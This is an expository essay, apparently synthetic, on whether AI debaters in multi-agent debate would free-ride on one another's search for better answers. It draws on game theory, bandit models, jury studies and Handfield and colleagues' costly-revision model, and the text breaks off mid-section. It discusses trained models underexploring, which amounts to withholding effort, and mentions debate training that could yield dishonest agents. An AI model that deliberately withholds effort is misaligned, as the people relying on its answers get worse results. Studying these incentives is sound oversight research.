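# Free-riding on exploration in debate between AI systems

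## Debate between AI systems and the question of who does the searching

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several AI systems, usually large language models, answer the same question, respond to one another, and arrive at a single result. Researchers use it to get better answers out of existing models and study it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A debate can settle on a good answer only if some participant comes up with it. Searching for that answer takes effort from the participant who does it, but the whole group may benefit. Economists call it free-riding when someone contributes less than would be best for the group because they benefit from what others contribute. The question here is whether AI debaters have a reason to free-ride on one another's searching.

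For example, in early 2026 a Mastodon user asked four AI products (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four said to walk (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. People often make this mistake too. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, more than a quarter of 10,000 people chose walking. Newer models still made this type of mistake in July 2026, when Wu, Xue and colleagues tested twelve of them on 1,145 similar problems (2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*). The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, but Wu and colleagues had deliberately kept problems that tripped up a strong model, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

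Suppose three models debate the car-wash question and all three open with "walk". Each then reads two other answers that agree with its own. Any of them could look for an objection, and a single question can be enough to reveal one. When Jo followed the wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 95% of runs, though Jo concedes that the question was leading. In the debate, nobody outside supplies that question, so one of the models has to look for a flaw in an answer that seems fine, without knowing whether there is one. If it finds the flaw, the other two can read about it in the next round and correct their answers too. If searching has some downside for the searcher, a self-interested person would therefore have a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Does the same reasoning apply to trained models?

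Shared mistakes are common enough for this to matter. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

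p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would do so together 4% of the time if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.25, the value that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, the rate doubles to 8%. In those cases there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to look further.

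### Two kinds of debate

In deliberative debate the models work towards a joint answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the usual form, taking their inspiration from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. It runs like this:

1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. Each model gets the question again, together with the other models' answers and reasoning, and writes an updated answer.
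3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds, or until all the answers match.
4. If the answers still differ, a majority vote decides, or a further model merges them.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of one chatbot for two rounds. The stopping rule in step 3 comes from the version Estornell and Liu describe in *Multi-LLM Debate*. In the car-wash case, if all three models first answer "walk", they have already reached consensus, so the debate can end before any of them reads the others' answers.

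Researchers disagree about how much debate improves accuracy. Du and colleagues reported clear gains, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of at most about one percentage point over a plain vote, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports no gain or a loss in most comparisons. Du and colleagues also saw groups in which every first answer was wrong and the final one was right, so debate can produce a correct answer that none of the systems started with, although it doesn't do so reliably.

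Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed competitive debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, which would make honesty the winning strategy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is a later example with language models that learned by debating copies of themselves.

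Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Under these rules, an agent that switches arguments admits defeat, so Alice would have lost if she had dropped Alaska on her second turn and proposed Hawaii, however good Hawaii might be.

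The two protocols give debaters different goals. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models a competitive debater as maximising the probability that the judge sides with it, and a consensus-seeking debater, as in the deliberative protocol, as maximising the probability that the debaters agree. Neither goal refers to the truth. Two consensus-seeking debaters who both say "walk" have already reached their goal. In a competitive debate, a debater who notices the missing car can win by pointing it out, so it keeps the gain from its discovery. Free-riding should therefore be more likely in the deliberative protocol.

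### Public goods and three games

Exploration means looking for answers or objections other than those already on the table, without knowing whether they are better. In a deliberative debate, the results of exploration are a public good because they benefit everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to provide them. Whether free-riding will persist depends on whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

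Suppose two debaters, A and B, can each either search or wait. A debater that searches loses 4 points, and both debaters gain equally from whatever the search finds. (The point values are invented.) This setup produces three classic games, depending on how much the first and second searches are worth. Each table lists A's payoff first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every search is worth 3 points to each debater.

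| | B searches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A searches** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A waits** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A search costs 4 and returns only 3 to the debater who makes it, so each debater does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had searched. Each search brings the group 6, well above its cost, but the searcher's share is too small to cover that cost.

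The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. Here, one search alone yields nothing usable, but two searches together are worth 8 points to each debater. The debaters might need both a flaw in the accepted answer, which one of them finds, and a replacement, which the other finds.

| | B searches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A searches** | 4, 4 | −4, 0 |
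| **A waits** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

A debater now gains nothing by free-riding on a partner who searches, since waiting loses the 4 points. It is an equilibrium for both to search, and also for both to wait, because a lone search is wasted effort. To choose searching, a debater needs to be confident that the other will search too.

In the snowdrift game, also known as chicken, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, but would prefer to sit in the car while the other shovels. In the debate version, the first search is worth 5 points to each debater and a second adds 3 more.

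| | B searches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A searches** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A waits** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better to search if B waits (1 point against 0) and to wait if B searches (5 against 4). If neither debater randomises, exactly one of them searches in equilibrium. This is a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma because some exploration still happens, but the pair earns 6 points instead of the 8 it would earn if both searched. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) find all three games in a mathematical model where changing one's mind lowers a debater's payoff. The model covers debaters in general, so applying its results to AI systems is an inference.

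### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A debater can free-ride only if it can avoid a burden and still get the benefit. Searching, revising a position, and reading and sending messages may each burden a debater, but they differ in how well they meet this condition.

Search cost is what a debater gives up to look for an alternative, such as computation, time or reward. Debate easily meets the condition, because the two models that produced no objection to "walk" can receive the third model's objection a round later.

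The computation that messages require gives an agent little reason to wait for others to search. Du and colleagues note that debate takes more computation than asking one model, and that passing every answer to every agent takes a lot of it in large groups, so they had a model summarise the answers first when five or more agents took part. But each agent reads the others' messages whether or not it has searched, so waiting doesn't reduce its reading. Waiting may reduce its writing somewhat, since setting out a new objection may take more words than agreeing. Chen and colleagues treat competitive debate as what game theorists call cheap talk, an exchange of messages that take no resources to send.

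Revision cost is what a debater loses each time it changes its position, whoever caused the change. Whether a debater can avoid it depends on what counts as the benefit. If a debater gains only by ending up with the right answer itself, one that starts from "walk" has to change at least once and can avoid only needless changes. If all three debaters gain when the majority is right, it is enough for two of them to switch to "drive", and the third can hold on to "walk" until the end and still benefit. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, a debater cannot avoid the cost this way, because switching arguments loses the game and it has no teammate to switch instead.

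When a model writes a thousand extra words in search of an objection, whoever runs the model pays for them. That expense gives the model no reason to search less unless its training or instructions make it take the expense into account.

### From what a debater wants to what its training rewarded

In machine learning, a language model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, adjusts that rule in a loop. The model produces responses, a person or a program gives each one a score (the reward), and an update changes the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many repetitions, the model tends to behave as if it wanted a high score, whether or not it actually wants anything. So with a trained debater, it is more useful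 to ask what its training rewarded than to ask about motives such as pride, laziness or curiosity, as one would with a human.

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained small models for deliberative debates about mathematics. Some models, the generators, give first answers, and others, the critics, read and revise them. A generator earns 2 points for a correct answer, plus a length adjustment from +0.5 for the shortest answer in its batch to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity.

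This reward penalizes long searches. Suppose the shortest answer in the batch has a 40% chance of being right. It earns 2.5 points if right and nothing if wrong, so it averages 1 point. The longest answer earns 1.5 points if right and loses 0.5 if wrong, so it must be right more than 75% of the time to do better. A long search that raises the chance of being right from 40% to 70% is clearly worthwhile for whoever needs the answer, but the reward would train the model to skip it.

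The critics get the same score minus twice the share of generators that were right. If all the generators agreed on a correct answer, a critic that repeats it gets only the length adjustment, while a critic that corrects a unanimous mistake keeps the full 2 points. Pulici and colleagues started both roles from the same base model and trained them towards different goals by changing the scoring formula.

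Many debating models have had no training in debate. Du and colleagues used an ordinary chatbot, prompted it to take the other answers into account, and found it rather "agreeable", which they tentatively attributed to its earlier training on instructions and human feedback. Chen and colleagues' claim that such debaters maximise agreement is an assumption about how prompted models act, since nobody rewarded these models for agreeing during the debate.

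The link to game theory is closer when debaters do train together. If each update moves a debater towards higher reward, given how the others currently behave, training should settle near a Nash equilibrium, where no debater can gain by changing alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the success of competitive debate conditional on self-play converging to an equilibrium in which both debaters try to help the user. Irving and colleagues list convergence as one thing to hope for, and they warn that unstable training could produce agents that learn honesty, forget how to defend it, and then lose to dishonest ones.

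## Why exploration is a public good, and how much of it self-interested agents supply

If debaters that train together settle near a Nash equilibrium, how much they search depends on that equilibrium. Economists have worked out the equilibrium for self-interested agents who can see one another's findings, such as oil companies drilling in the same area. Those agents aren't AI systems, so every application of these results to trained debaters is an inference.

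### A one-shot search game

Suppose N debaters have all given the same answer, which is wrong with probability q. Each debater decides whether to search, without knowing what the others will do. Searching costs the searcher c and always turns up the right answer, which everyone then adopts. Being right at the end is worth w to each debater, and each debater that changes its answer pays a revision cost of r. (When r = 1, w is the debater's truth weight, the number of changes of mind it will accept in exchange for one more true belief.)

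A search makes no difference if the shared answer was right all along. If it was wrong, every debater gains w and pays r. On average, then, one search is worth

B = q(w − r)

to each debater. A debater that expects the others to wait gains by searching if B is greater than c. The group gains if N·B is greater than c, because all N debaters get the benefit and only one pays for it. When B lies between c/N and c, the debaters are in a prisoner's dilemma and nobody searches.

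When B is greater than c, the debaters are in a snowdrift game with N players, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In some of its equilibria, exactly one debater searches. This is the best outcome for the group, since a second search adds nothing, but the debaters need some way to settle who searches. Three copies of one chatbot with the same prompt have no way to do this, because they follow the same policy and can differ only by chance. The equilibrium that fits them is therefore one in which each searches with the same probability x.

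In that equilibrium, searching and waiting must pay equally well, or every debater would choose the better of the two. A searcher gets B − c. A debater that waits gets B, except when all N − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(N−1). Setting B − c equal to B − B(1 − x)^(N−1) gives

(1 − x)^(N−1) = c/B.

The probability that nobody searches is (1 − x)^N, which equals (c/B)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives this probability for the invented values q = 0.4, w = 10 and c = 0.8.

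| Revision cost r | Benefit to each debater, B | Chance that nobody searches, N = 2 | Chance that nobody searches, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 6% | 18% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 25% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |

With r = 2, each debater searches 75% of the time in a group of two but only 29% of the time in a group of five. The larger group is almost three times as likely to do no searching, even though a search would help more debaters. It also wastes effort, because two or more of its members search 46% of the time. Whatever the group's size, each debater gains an average of 2.4 points compared with nobody ever searching. If the five could appoint one searcher and split the cost, each would gain 3.04 points instead.

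The revision cost r discourages search indirectly. Free-riders incur it just as the searcher does, but a higher r makes finding a mistake less valuable to a debater that must then correct it. With these numbers, a lone searcher breaks even at r = 8 and a group of five breaks even at r = 9.6. Between those values, as in the last row of the table, no debater will search even though the group would gain if one did.

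The game assumes that every debater recognises the right answer on seeing it. If debaters who waited adopted a searcher's answer only 80% of the time, they would gain less from waiting. With five debaters and r = 2, the chance that nobody searches would then fall from 18% to 3%, and if the adoption rate were below 75%, every debater would search. The game also assumes that each debater is rewarded only for its own final answer, and a shared reward would change these figures.

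### Juries and committees

Voting theorists have studied the effect of group size since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong, a majority of many voters is more reliable than a majority of a few. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, takes the voters' information as given. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, objected that jurors' information depends on the size of the jury, because jurors on a larger jury have less reason to pay attention in court.

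Under majority rule, a vote matters only if the other votes are tied, much as a search in the search game matters only if nobody else searches. If the other members voted at random, they would tie half the time in a committee of three, but only 23% of the time in a committee of thirteen.

In Mukhopadhaya's model, attention can fall so much that a larger jury reaches the right verdict less often. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, showed that this depends on all jurors behaving alike. If jurors settle into different roles, accuracy reaches a maximum at a particular jury size and then stays level. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studied committees whose members want the same thing and make the best use of the information they choose to gather. Such a committee has an optimal size, but exceeding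 it does little harm, because any larger committee still does better than one with two members fewer than the optimum.

Members may also choose how much to learn, not only whether to learn. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition*, each member learns less as the committee grows, eventually almost nothing, yet the committee's total information can still increase. So economists broadly agree that individual effort falls in larger groups, but disagree about whether the group ends up worse informed. If debaters behaved like committee members, adding more of them would not reliably increase searching, though it would not always be harmful.

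Whoever sets up the committee can also change how it decides. According to *Information Acquisition in Committees*, the best rule from a broad class of voting rules is not ex-post efficient, which means it sometimes picks an option other than the one the evidence favours. A group may have to accept some bad decisions to give its members a reason to look for evidence.

### Searching over several rounds

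In the one-shot game a search always succeeds, but in practice a debater may look for a better answer and find nothing. That failure is some evidence that there isn't one. If the other debaters can see the failure, they learn from it too, and everyone has to decide whether searching further is worthwhile.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, modelled this problem with two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two arms (levers). Each player has one machine and continually divides their effort between its arms. The safe arm pays a known amount s per unit of time. The risky arm is either bad for all players, and never pays, or good for all of them, and pays lump sums at random moments, averaging g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. Everyone sees what the others do and receive, so the first lump sum from any player's risky arm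 proves to all of them that the risky arm is good.

In a debate, the safe arm would correspond to repeating the accepted answer and the risky arm to working on an alternative. A player gives up the safe payoff while experimenting. Many debates reward only the final answer, so a comparable loss would have to come from something like the length penalty that Pulici and colleagues used.

As long as the risky arm pays nothing, the players become more pessimistic about it. Suppose they initially believe the arm is good with probability 0.5, and a good arm would have paid out by now with probability 0.1. If it hasn't, Bayes' rule lowers their belief to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. In continuous time the belief p falls at the rate Kλp(1 − p), where λ is how often a good arm pays out and K is the number of players experimenting, so it falls five times as fast with five players experimenting as with one.

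Keller and colleagues first ask what the players should do if they cooperate to maximise their joint payoff. All of them should use the risky arm until the belief falls to

p*_N = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

and then all of them should give up. Here μ is the rate at which players discount future payoffs, divided by λ, so it is higher for impatient players. The cut-off falls as N rises because a discovery is worth more to a larger group, which should therefore put up with more failures before it stops.

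Self-interested players stop experimenting too soon. Keller and colleagues show that there is only one equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy and that strategy depends only on the current belief. In this equilibrium, experimentation ends at p*_1, the belief at which a lone player would stop, however many players there are.

With s = 1, g = 2, μ = 1 and N = 5, the group should stop exploring when its belief that the arm is good falls to 1/7, but self-interested players stop at 1/3. Suppose the players start at a belief of 1/2 and the arm is in fact good. The chance that it yields nothing before the belief falls to p is the odds at p, p/(1 − p), divided by the starting odds. The starting odds are 1, the odds at 1/3 are 1/2, and the odds at 1/7 are 1/6. Self-interested players therefore miss a good arm half the time, while cooperating players would miss it one time in six.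 A player with no partners would also miss it half the time, so the other four don't raise the chance of ever finding it.

Five players can even search more slowly than one. At a belief of 0.4, a single player would still put all their effort into the risky arm. By Keller and colleagues' formula, each of the five would put in about 3%, so together they would do about a sixth of what one player would do alone. The five put in full effort only until the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.48, and after that each would rather wait for news from the others.

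The cause is the same gap between private and group benefit as in the one-shot game. A cooperating group keeps experimenting until each player's benefit from one more experiment falls to 1/N of its cost, because all N players benefit. A self-interested player stops sooner because they weigh only their own benefit against the whole cost.

### Encouragement, turns and threats

Players may also have a reason to experiment more in a group than alone. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, trace this idea to Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris, who in 1999 analysed a similar game with noisier payoffs. Players in that game free-ride, but they also experiment hoping to get the others to experiment later, which Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect.

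Keller and colleagues' slot-machine game has no encouragement effect. The effect requires that one player's experiment make the others more likely to experiment later, and that their later experiments be useful to that player. In this game, only a lump sum can make players more optimistic about the risky arm. Once it arrives, everybody knows that the arm is good, and the player who found this out has nothing left to learn from the others.

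Encouragement may be stronger in some debates than in others. Once a model has pointed out that the car has to be at the car wash, further searching is pointless. But if a model suggests a promising first step in a long proof, other models might take it further, and the model that suggested it would then benefit from their work.

Even where the effect exists, it can be small. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives an example with five players in which a bad risky arm also pays out, but only a fifth as often as a good one. A single payout therefore makes players more confident that the arm is good but doesn't prove it. A lone player would stop experimenting when the believed probability that the arm is good falls to 0.455, and five players in the symmetric equilibrium stop at 0.450. If the players cooperated, they would continue until it fell to 0.270.

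Players can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues describe equilibria in which, at certain beliefs, one player experiments while the others free-ride, and the roles change as the belief falls. If the roles change a finite number of times, the search still ends at the lone player's cut-off, because the last player to experiment has no reason to do more than they would alone. But the players reach the cut-off faster than in the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone holds back at once. Their total payoff is also higher, and it rises as they share the work more evenly.

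One player can't do all the solo experimenting in equilibrium, however. If one of two players did, the free-rider would have better prospects than the other player and so be more willing to experiment. The free-rider would then start experimenting at beliefs where the other was supposed to experiment alone, and the other would prefer to stop. The two therefore have to swap roles at least once.

If players could take infinitely many, ever shorter turns at experimenting, nobody would have a last turn. Keller and colleagues show that the group could then do almost as much experimenting as it should, though still too slowly. Debates can't use this arrangement because debaters move in rounds, and Hörner and colleagues point out that such equilibria have no equivalent when players move at separate points in time.

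Hörner and colleagues get closer to efficiency in another way, by letting strategies depend on players' past actions as well as the current belief. If one player switches to the safe arm too early, the others stop experimenting too, which leaves that player nobody to free-ride on. When news arrives continuously in small amounts, this threat can support fully efficient experimentation. In the example with the occasionally paying bad arm, it lowers the stopping point from 0.450 to 0.399, a little over a quarter of the way to the efficient level.

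The threat is weakest when one success proves that the risky arm is good, as with Keller and colleagues' machines. A player who shirks just before the end can't be made worse off for it afterwards. If someone else has a breakthrough, everyone will use the risky arm from then on, and if nobody does, everyone was about to stop anyway. The best the group can do is experiment at full effort down to the belief at which a lone player would stop. The table compares the outcomes for s = 1, g = 2, μ = 1 and a starting belief of 1/2. Payoffs are discounted averages per unit of time, scaled so that always using the safe arm gives 1.

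| | Belief at which the search ends | Chance of missing a good arm | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| Five players, symmetric equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.152 |
| Five players, best equilibrium with threats | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.218 |
| Five players, cooperating | 1/7 | 1/6 | 1.291 |

Threats recover nearly half of what the five players lose in the symmetric equilibrium by not cooperating, but only because the players find a good arm sooner, not because they find one more often. Threats also take time to carry out. Hörner and colleagues' results hold when players can react to one another after very short intervals, whereas Du and colleagues mostly ran their debates for two rounds, which leaves little opportunity for punishment.

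### When the others can't see the results

In all these games, every player sees every result. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) changed this assumption in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*. In their game, two players take turns choosing between a safe and a risky arm. Each sees which arm the other chooses, but not the resulting payoff.

For comparison, Renault and colleagues first solve the game with visible results. In every Nash equilibrium of that game, the players together make exactly as many unsuccessful experiments as one player would make alone. Renault and colleagues also show how a player can gain by waiting. Suppose the belief is just high enough to justify one more experiment, even though its expected immediate payoff is negative. If player 1 makes the experiment and fails, the search is over. If player 1 skips the turn, player 2 faces the same belief and makes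 the experiment instead, so player 1 gets the same information without bearing the expected loss.

Players experiment more when their results are hidden from each other. If one player keeps choosing the risky arm, its partner can't rule out that the arm has already succeeded. The partner therefore stays more optimistic than it would be if it saw the failures, and experiments for longer. Each player can exploit this by continuing after a failure so that the partner will experiment again and reveal something useful, which makes a player willing to run one experiment to get the benefit of two.

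Renault and colleagues prove that players never experiment less when results are hidden than when they are visible. They prove a stronger result for equilibria in which players use no randomisation and draw sensible conclusions from unexpected moves. In these equilibria, if the arm is bad and the starting belief is high enough for a lone player to experiment, the number of experiments is more than the socially optimal number minus two and at most twice the optimum. So hiding results can lead players to search too much instead of too little. Equilibria of this kind don't exist for all parameter values, and the proofs cover only two players.

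The usual deliberative debate resembles the game with visible results, since each model reads the others' answers and reasoning. Hiding that reasoning might make models search more if they responded to incentives as the game's players do, but it would also delay their correcting one another. In the game, a successful player eventually reveals the discovery by staying with the risky arm, whereas a model that kept its objection to itself would need some other way to share it.

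Hiding results does not always stop free-riding either. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) studies learning algorithms that choose repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards. An algorithm's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. For a good algorithm working alone, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. An algorithm that watches another one explore can keep its regret below a fixed limit. If the explorer's regret grows slowly enough, the free-rider only has to see which options the explorer picks, not the rewards, because a successful explorer picks the best option most of the time.

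Jung and colleagues' explorer follows a fixed procedure and doesn't explore less when another algorithm copies it. Their result is therefore about how much an algorithm can gain by free-riding, and doesn't show whether any of them would still explore if all the algorithms could adapt.

### People in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested Keller and colleagues' game on 100 people in Sydney, in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points per second. The risky arm had an even chance of being good, and a good one paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds. Each group played six games, which ended at random times and lasted two minutes on average. Participants received money for one game, chosen at random.

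In half the groups, all members had the same type of risky arm, so a partner's results were informative. In the other half, the computer drew the type of each member's arm independently. Participants could see their partners' choices and payoffs in both conditions, but with independent arms this told them nothing about their own arm. The table gives the percentage of time participants spent on the risky arm before they knew it was good, and how often exactly one group member was using it.

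| | Two players, shared type | Two players, independent | Three players, shared type | Three players, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky arm, overall | 59.4 | 81.8 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| At beliefs where free-riding should occur | 50.5 | 77.6 | 51.0 | 77.9 |
| At more optimistic beliefs | 67.5 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 93.2 |
| Time with exactly one experimenter | 63.4 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 8.0 |

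People experimented much less when they could learn from their partners. This alone doesn't prove that they were free-riding, because seeing partners fail also gives people good reason to become pessimistic sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore looked separately at beliefs between 0.23 and roughly 0.35, and found that the difference was just as clear. In that range a lone player should always use the risky arm, but in the equilibria of Keller and colleagues at least one member of a group leaves the experimenting to others.

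But there was also a gap at more optimistic beliefs, where even a selfish player with partners should experiment all the time. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that participants may have tried to time their free-riding correctly but started too early. If so, experimentation should have fallen more in groups with a shared type than in the others as beliefs became less optimistic. They found this in groups of two, but not in groups of three. There is therefore strong evidence that people hold back when others can supply the information, but weaker evidence that they do so at the beliefs where theory predicts it.

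Participants used what their partners found and benefited from it, though free-riding reduced the benefit. Eye-tracking showed that, in groups of two, 39% of their glances at payoffs went to their partner's when the arms were of the same type, compared with 14% when the arms were independent. They also earned more when the arms were of the same type, by about 20% in groups of two and 45% in groups of three, though the difference in groups of two was only marginally significant.

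Participants switched back and forth between arms rather than settling on the equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues identify as best for the group, in which everyone experiments up to the point where a lone player would stop. In groups of two, they changed arms about three times per game with a shared type and less than once with independent types. Long stretches with a single experimenter fit the turn-taking equilibria better, although nobody had told participants to take turns and they couldn't discuss it.

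Participants also kept experimenting for longer than self-interested players should. A self-interested player should stop once the belief falls below the lone player's cut-off. In the few games that lasted long enough for this to happen, participants with a shared type still spent between a third and a half of their time on the risky arm, and those with independent types spent even more.

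## A model of debate in which changing one's mind is costly

In the slot-machine games, every attempt to learn something is costly to the player who makes it. In Handfield and colleagues' model, making an argument has no cost, and a debater bears a cost only when an argument forces it to change its mind. An argument that rules out a mistake helps both debaters, because neither can make that mistake afterwards. But only a debater that held the mistaken view has to change its mind, so each may prefer that the other be the one to do so.

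### How a debate runs

Two debaters discuss n propositions, each of which is either true or false. A position assigns a truth value to every proposition, so there are 2ⁿ possible positions. The car-wash question, for example, could come down to three propositions:

- P₁: The car has to be at the car wash.
- P₂: The car gets there only if somebody drives it.
- P₃: The owner should drive.

All three are true, so the true position is (1,1,1). A debater that accepts both facts but still recommends walking holds the position (1,1,0).

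An argument consists of premises and a conclusion, and it permanently removes every position that accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. The main version of the model has three propositions and two premises per argument, so each argument removes exactly one of the eight positions. For example, "P₁ and P₂, therefore P₃" removes (1,1,0). Handfield and colleagues call the positions that have not been removed tenable.

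A debate goes like this:

1. Each debater starts from a random position.
2. With probability δ there is another turn. Otherwise the debate ends, which can happen before anyone has spoken.
3. Chance decides which of the two speaks.
4. The speaker picks at random among the arguments that its strategy allows, or passes if there are none.
5. If the argument removes a debater's position, that debater moves to the nearest tenable position, meaning the one that changes its view on the fewest propositions. Chance breaks ties. The debate then returns to step 2.

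In the basic version, debaters never make an argument that would remove the true position. One sentence of the supplement describes δ as the probability that the debate ends, but in the formulas it is the probability that the debate continues. With δ = 0.8, a debate therefore lasts four turns on average, or two per debater.

A sound argument can move a debater further from the truth. When an argument refutes (1,1,0), three positions are equally near. One is the truth, but in the other two, (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), the debater still recommends walking and also denies one of the two facts. Averaged over the seven false positions, the first forced move adds only one seventh of a true belief. The debater learns from an argument that its position is wrong, but not which of the remaining positions is closest to the truth. Handfield and colleagues use this kind of uncertainty to defend their assumption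 that debaters dislike revising.

A debater's payoff at the end is

u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of its beliefs that are true at the end, d is the number of times it changed its view on any proposition, and w is its truth weight. A debater with w = 2.5 will accept up to two and a half changes of mind for one more true belief. The partner's beliefs don't enter its payoff at all. If every debate ended after one forced move, the move would be worth making only for debaters with a truth weight above 7.

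### What a helpful partner saves

Suppose the truth is (1,1,1) and a debater with w = 2.5 holds (0,0,1), so one of its three beliefs is true. If it never changes its beliefs, it gets 2.5.

Now suppose the debater's partner first removes the other six false positions. When a further argument removes (0,0,1), the debater can only move to the truth, so it changes its view on two propositions and gets 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. Handfield and colleagues describe this partner as the ideal cooperative debater, and the debater that benefits as a free-rider, because the partner eliminates the alternatives for it.

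Without that help, the debater could keep removing its own position until it arrives at the truth. An unlucky route is

001 → 000 → 010 → 110 → 100 → 101 → 111,

which takes six changes of mind and pays 1.5, less than never moving. Most routes are shorter. Working through all of them by the model's rules, and assuming that the debate lasts long enough, gives an average of 4.1 changes.

| | True beliefs at the end | Changes of mind | Payoff |
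|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Search alone, the route above | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Search alone, average | 3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Partner clears the way first | 3 | 2 | 5.5 |

On average, this debater would rather search alone than leave its mistakes in place, but it would most like its partner to do the searching. The payoffs have the same order as in the snowdrift game.

### Seventeen strategies

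A debater picks a single strategy for the whole debate rather than choosing its arguments one by one. The strategy fixes the kind of premises and conclusion it uses. Handfield and colleagues write each strategy as two symbols, one for the premises and one for the conclusion. S+ means that the speaker accepts all the statements in question, and S− means that the speaker rejects at least one of them. O+ and O− mean the same for the other debater. The four options for premises and four for conclusions give sixteen strategies. The seventeenth, Exit, is to refuse to debate, which ends the debate for both debaters.

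With three propositions, the definitions determine whose position each strategy can remove. The table covers the strategies that matter most for the results.

| Strategy | Group | Whose position it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| S+S− | Bold | The speaker's, every time |
| S+S+ | Conservative | Never the speaker's, sometimes the other's |
| S+O+ | Compromising | Sometimes the speaker's, never the other's |
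| O−S− | Compromising | Sometimes the speaker's, never the other's |
| O−S+ | Refusenik | Nobody's |
| Exit | Refusenik | Nobody's |

Each two-symbol strategy has a mirror image in which S and O trade places. A debater that uses O+O−, the mirror image of S+S−, removes its partner's position every time it speaks. If both debaters hold the same position, a bold argument makes both of them move.

The bold strategies find the truth fastest and cause the most revision. A debater using S+S− keeps arguing itself out of its positions until it reaches the truth, where it has no valid argument against its own position. Pairs with at least one bold debater tend to end up with the most accurate beliefs. Two conservative debaters or two refuseniks do much worse. Results for compromising strategies vary widely.

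### Who argues, and who waits

A debate with three propositions has only 2,816 possible states, so Handfield and colleagues could calculate exact expected payoffs for every pair of strategies. They then looked for cooperative dilemmas, in which one strategy (cooperation) belongs to a pair with the highest possible average payoff, while another (defection) appears in an equilibrium with a lower average payoff. Two cooperators must also do better than two defectors, and a partner's cooperation must never lower a debater's payoff and must sometimes raise it. The table gives their results for δ = 0.8, leaving out equilibria in which debaters randomise.

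| Truth weight w | Pairs with the highest average payoff | Equilibria | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | S−O− with S−O−; O−S− with O−S− | Exit with Exit; Exit with S+S+ | Prisoner's dilemma: S−O− against S+S+ |
| 3.5 | S−O− with O+O−; O−S− with S+S− | Exit with Exit; S+S− with S+O+ | Stag hunt: S−O− against S+O+. Snowdrift: a bold strategy against S+O+ |
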